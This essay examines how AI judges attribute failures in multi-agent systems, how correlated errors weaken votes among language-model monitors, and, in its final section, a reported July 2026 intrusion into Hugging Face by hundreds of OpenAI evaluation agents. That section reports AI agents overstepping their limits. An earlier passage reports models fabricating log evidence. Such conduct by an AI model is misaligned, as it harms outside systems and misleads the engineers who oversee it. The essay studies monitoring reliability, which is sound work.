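*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed automated failure attribution as a research problem and introduced a benchmark for it, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An automated judge must name the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Its answer counts as correct only if it matches that of three human experts, who spent about 84 hours on the logs.

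The main experiments used the language model GPT-4o. It named the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once (53.5% of cases) and found the exact step most often when it went through the log one step at a time (14.2%). Random choices would have scored about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so even the best method was barely better than chance at finding the step.

The next table shows the highest scores in the 2026 studies named here.

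| Benchmark | Source of the failures | Average length of log | Right agent or role | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Ordinary runs | 22 steps | 72% | 53% |
| Chen and colleagues' benchmark | Ordinary runs | not given | 67% | 33% |
| LongRCA Bench | Ordinary runs | 156 steps | 54% | 24% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text logs | Deliberately planted errors | 7.5 steps in the full set | 85% | 80% |

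Scores on Who&When have improved greatly in a year, partly because the models are better, but long logs remain difficult. When Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole log at once, it identified the exact step in 40% of the short logs, which average about nine steps, but in only 3% of the longer ones, which average 52. A method that examined the log in several rounds reached 36% on the longer logs with the same model, so accuracy also depends on how the judge reads the log.

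The high scores for finding planted errors need the most caution. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution for single agents on the Who&When Pro benchmark as nearly saturated, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) showed that a judge can sometimes find a planted error without understanding it. In one of the benchmark's systems, the agents' written reasoning stopped at the planted error in 310 of 311 logs, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

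Xu and Gao trained two small models on these logs, and both scored at least 99.7%. When they added relevant reasoning to the steps after the error, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, although the error was in the same place. The same change lowered untrained judges' accuracy by at most nine points. The method that scored 80% in the table uses untrained judges, so this shortcut probably does not explain its result. Planted errors may still be easier to find than natural ones for other reasons.

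An engineer who always replaced the agent named by the best judge on Who&When would replace the wrong one in 28% of failures. The earlier rough estimate for airline crews was about 0.1%. Judges are far from accurate enough to disable agents automatically, but they can suggest where to look first. They may also be more reliable over many failures than over one. In the 2025 study, all three methods of reading the logs correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, even though they were often wrong about individual cases.

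### Running the task again

Unlike a pilot, an engineer can test a diagnosis by restarting the task from just before the suspected mistake. When Chen and colleagues let a judge do this, its accuracy in identifying the exact step where the mistake occurred rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain is small, perhaps because a rerun can only test steps the judge already suspects.

*CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, recommends changing the model, its instructions and its tools separately when rerunning a task to find a fault. If the engineers cannot isolate the cause, they leave it labelled "unknown" so that they don't retrain a working model to compensate for a broken tool.

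Reruns can also produce false confirmation, because a language model may behave differently each time. Suppose that a task succeeds in 80% of reruns after an engineer replaces the faulty agent, but also in 30% of reruns after the engineer replaces a healthy one. A single success favours the diagnosis by only 80 to 30, or 2.7 to 1. Four successes in five reruns favour it by

(0.8⁴ × 0.2) / (0.3⁴ × 0.7) = 14 to 1.

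An engineer who stops after one good result may therefore keep the faulty agent and believe the problem is solved.

### Root causes in cloud services

AI systems also diagnose faults in ordinary software. A cloud service may consist of dozens of small programs that call one another, so one slow database can make many healthy programs look faulty. In the OpenRCA benchmark, a model receives the logs, measurements and request histories from such a failure and must identify which component failed, when and why. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), the benchmark contains 335 real failure cases, and the best model in the original tests solved about 11% of them, even with an agent designed for the task.

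*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tested 11 language models on 754 cases covering 57 types of fault. The best accuracy was 78% on one test application and 68% on another. These figures can't be compared with OpenRCA's to measure progress, because the two benchmarks use different cases and scoring.

A correct answer can come from an incomplete investigation. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, GPT-5 named the right cause without gathering all the evidence needed to confirm it in 33% of cases on the first application and 29% on the second. An engineer who reads such a report has little basis for telling it from a wrong one. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) lists fabricated evidence, such as an alert or log entry that does not exist, among the reasoning failures of openly available models on similar tasks. An engineer can easily expose that error by looking up the alert or entry.

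Stronger models may still have these problems. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a study that ran five models on all of OpenRCA and found that the main failures persisted in the more capable models and that better prompts alone did not eliminate them.

These benchmarks score only the model's answer, so they cannot show how often a wrong report would lead an engineer to restart or isolate a healthy program. No published experiment seems to have tested this. The cockpit trials suggest that some engineers would follow a wrong report, but engineers can often search the logs themselves before acting.

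### Programs that fail together

One remedy for an unreliable monitor is to use several and take a vote, which works well if their errors are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption for ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without working together, and the researchers ran each one on a million test cases.

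Most of the programs were very reliable, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if their failures were independent. Some cases were harder than others, and programmers who had never met made mistakes on the same ones.

Developers train language models on much of the same text, so an agent and its monitor may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had guessed at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often, so buying monitors from different companies may not help much. More accurate models agreed on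 wrong answers more often.

The study's averages also allow a rough estimate of how often two models are wrong together. The models in a typical pair gave the same answer to 69% of all questions, and to 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. At least one was therefore wrong on about

(1 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.24) = 41%

of questions. They gave the same wrong answer to 24% of these, or about 10% of all questions. Since shared wrong answers make up 60% of the cases in which both were wrong, both must have been wrong on about 16%. Each model was wrong on about 29% of questions, so independent errors would have coincided on only 0.29² = 8%. The models failed together about twice as often as that, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4.

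*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote often missed the right answer because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weaker models alone do not explain the vote's lower accuracy, since 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time and erred independently would produce a correct majority 95% of the time.

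Asking each model the same question several times may not reveal an error that the models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. All four models got the same six questions wrong, and they tended to repeat their shared wrong answers when asked again. The sample is too small to establish how common such errors are, but agreement between different companies' models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses.

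### A two-out-of-three vote

Suppose that three monitors each judge whether a particular agent is faulty, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of the time. Now suppose that in a share r of cases all three monitors give the same verdict for the same reason, right or wrong, and that they otherwise err independently. The correlation between any two monitors' errors is then r, and the majority is wrong in

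0.1r + 0.028(1 − r)

of cases.

| Correlation, r | Majority wrong | All three wrong | Chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.4 | 5.7% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When the monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.4, a majority vote still nearly halves the error rate of a single monitor. But an engineer who assumed the errors were independent would expect a unanimous verdict to be wrong about once in 700 cases, when it would be wrong about once in 20. In most of the cases where the majority is wrong, the monitors all agree, so there is no disagreement to warn the engineer.

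Adding monitors would not solve this, because a larger vote removes only independent errors. At the same correlation, even a very large panel would be wrong in 4% of cases. The rule that three units can locate one faulty unit, which Antonante and colleagues apply to self-driving software, does not help either, because it assumes that a healthy tester never makes a mistake.

Adding a different kind of monitor to a language model may help locate more faults than adding a second language model. Xu and Gao tested GPT-4.1 on 163 failures alongside a simple classifier that used only the words in the current step. Each located 82 of the errors, and at least one was right in 128 cases, or 79%. They had 36 correct answers in common, compared with about 41 expected if their successes had been unrelated. The classifier did best on planted errors, which may contain telltale words, and found only 20%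 of the natural ones, so it would probably help less in ordinary use.

When two monitors disagree, the system can at least refer the case to a person. To choose a useful pair, engineers could measure how often candidate monitors give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of shared wrong answers by the number of cases in which at least one model was wrong. This excludes cases that both models got right, which matters because two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their few errors are unrelated.

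All these correlations come from exam-style questions or small comparisons of judges. Monitors that read logs might be less correlated, particularly if each receives different evidence. For example, one might see the agents' messages while another sees the state of the files the agents changed. Monitors could be more correlated if they all read the same misleading summary.

### Tracing the July 2026 intrusion

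On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. OpenAI traced the intrusion on 20 July to its own agents running in an evaluation and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that independently investigated the agents' behaviour, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

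The benchmarks test whether one responsible agent can be identified, but this incident had hundreds. Stopping the most conspicuous agent would have left nearly all the others running. Stopping all 1,200 would have required no further diagnosis, much as pilots following Airbus's emergency procedure can switch off two air data units without finding out which sensors have frozen. It would also have halted about 500 agents that had not joined in. That matters little in an evaluation, but it could matter a lot if the agents were running a service that people depended on.

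OpenAI acted against agents that really were involved in the incident, so this was not a wrong shutdown. Nobody seems to have documented a case of engineers disabling a working AI agent or monitor that they mistook for a faulty one. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. When a crew shuts down an aircraft's working engine, the mistake leaves wreckage or an incident report, but an engineer who replaces the wrong agent may see the next run succeed by chance and never learn of the mistake.
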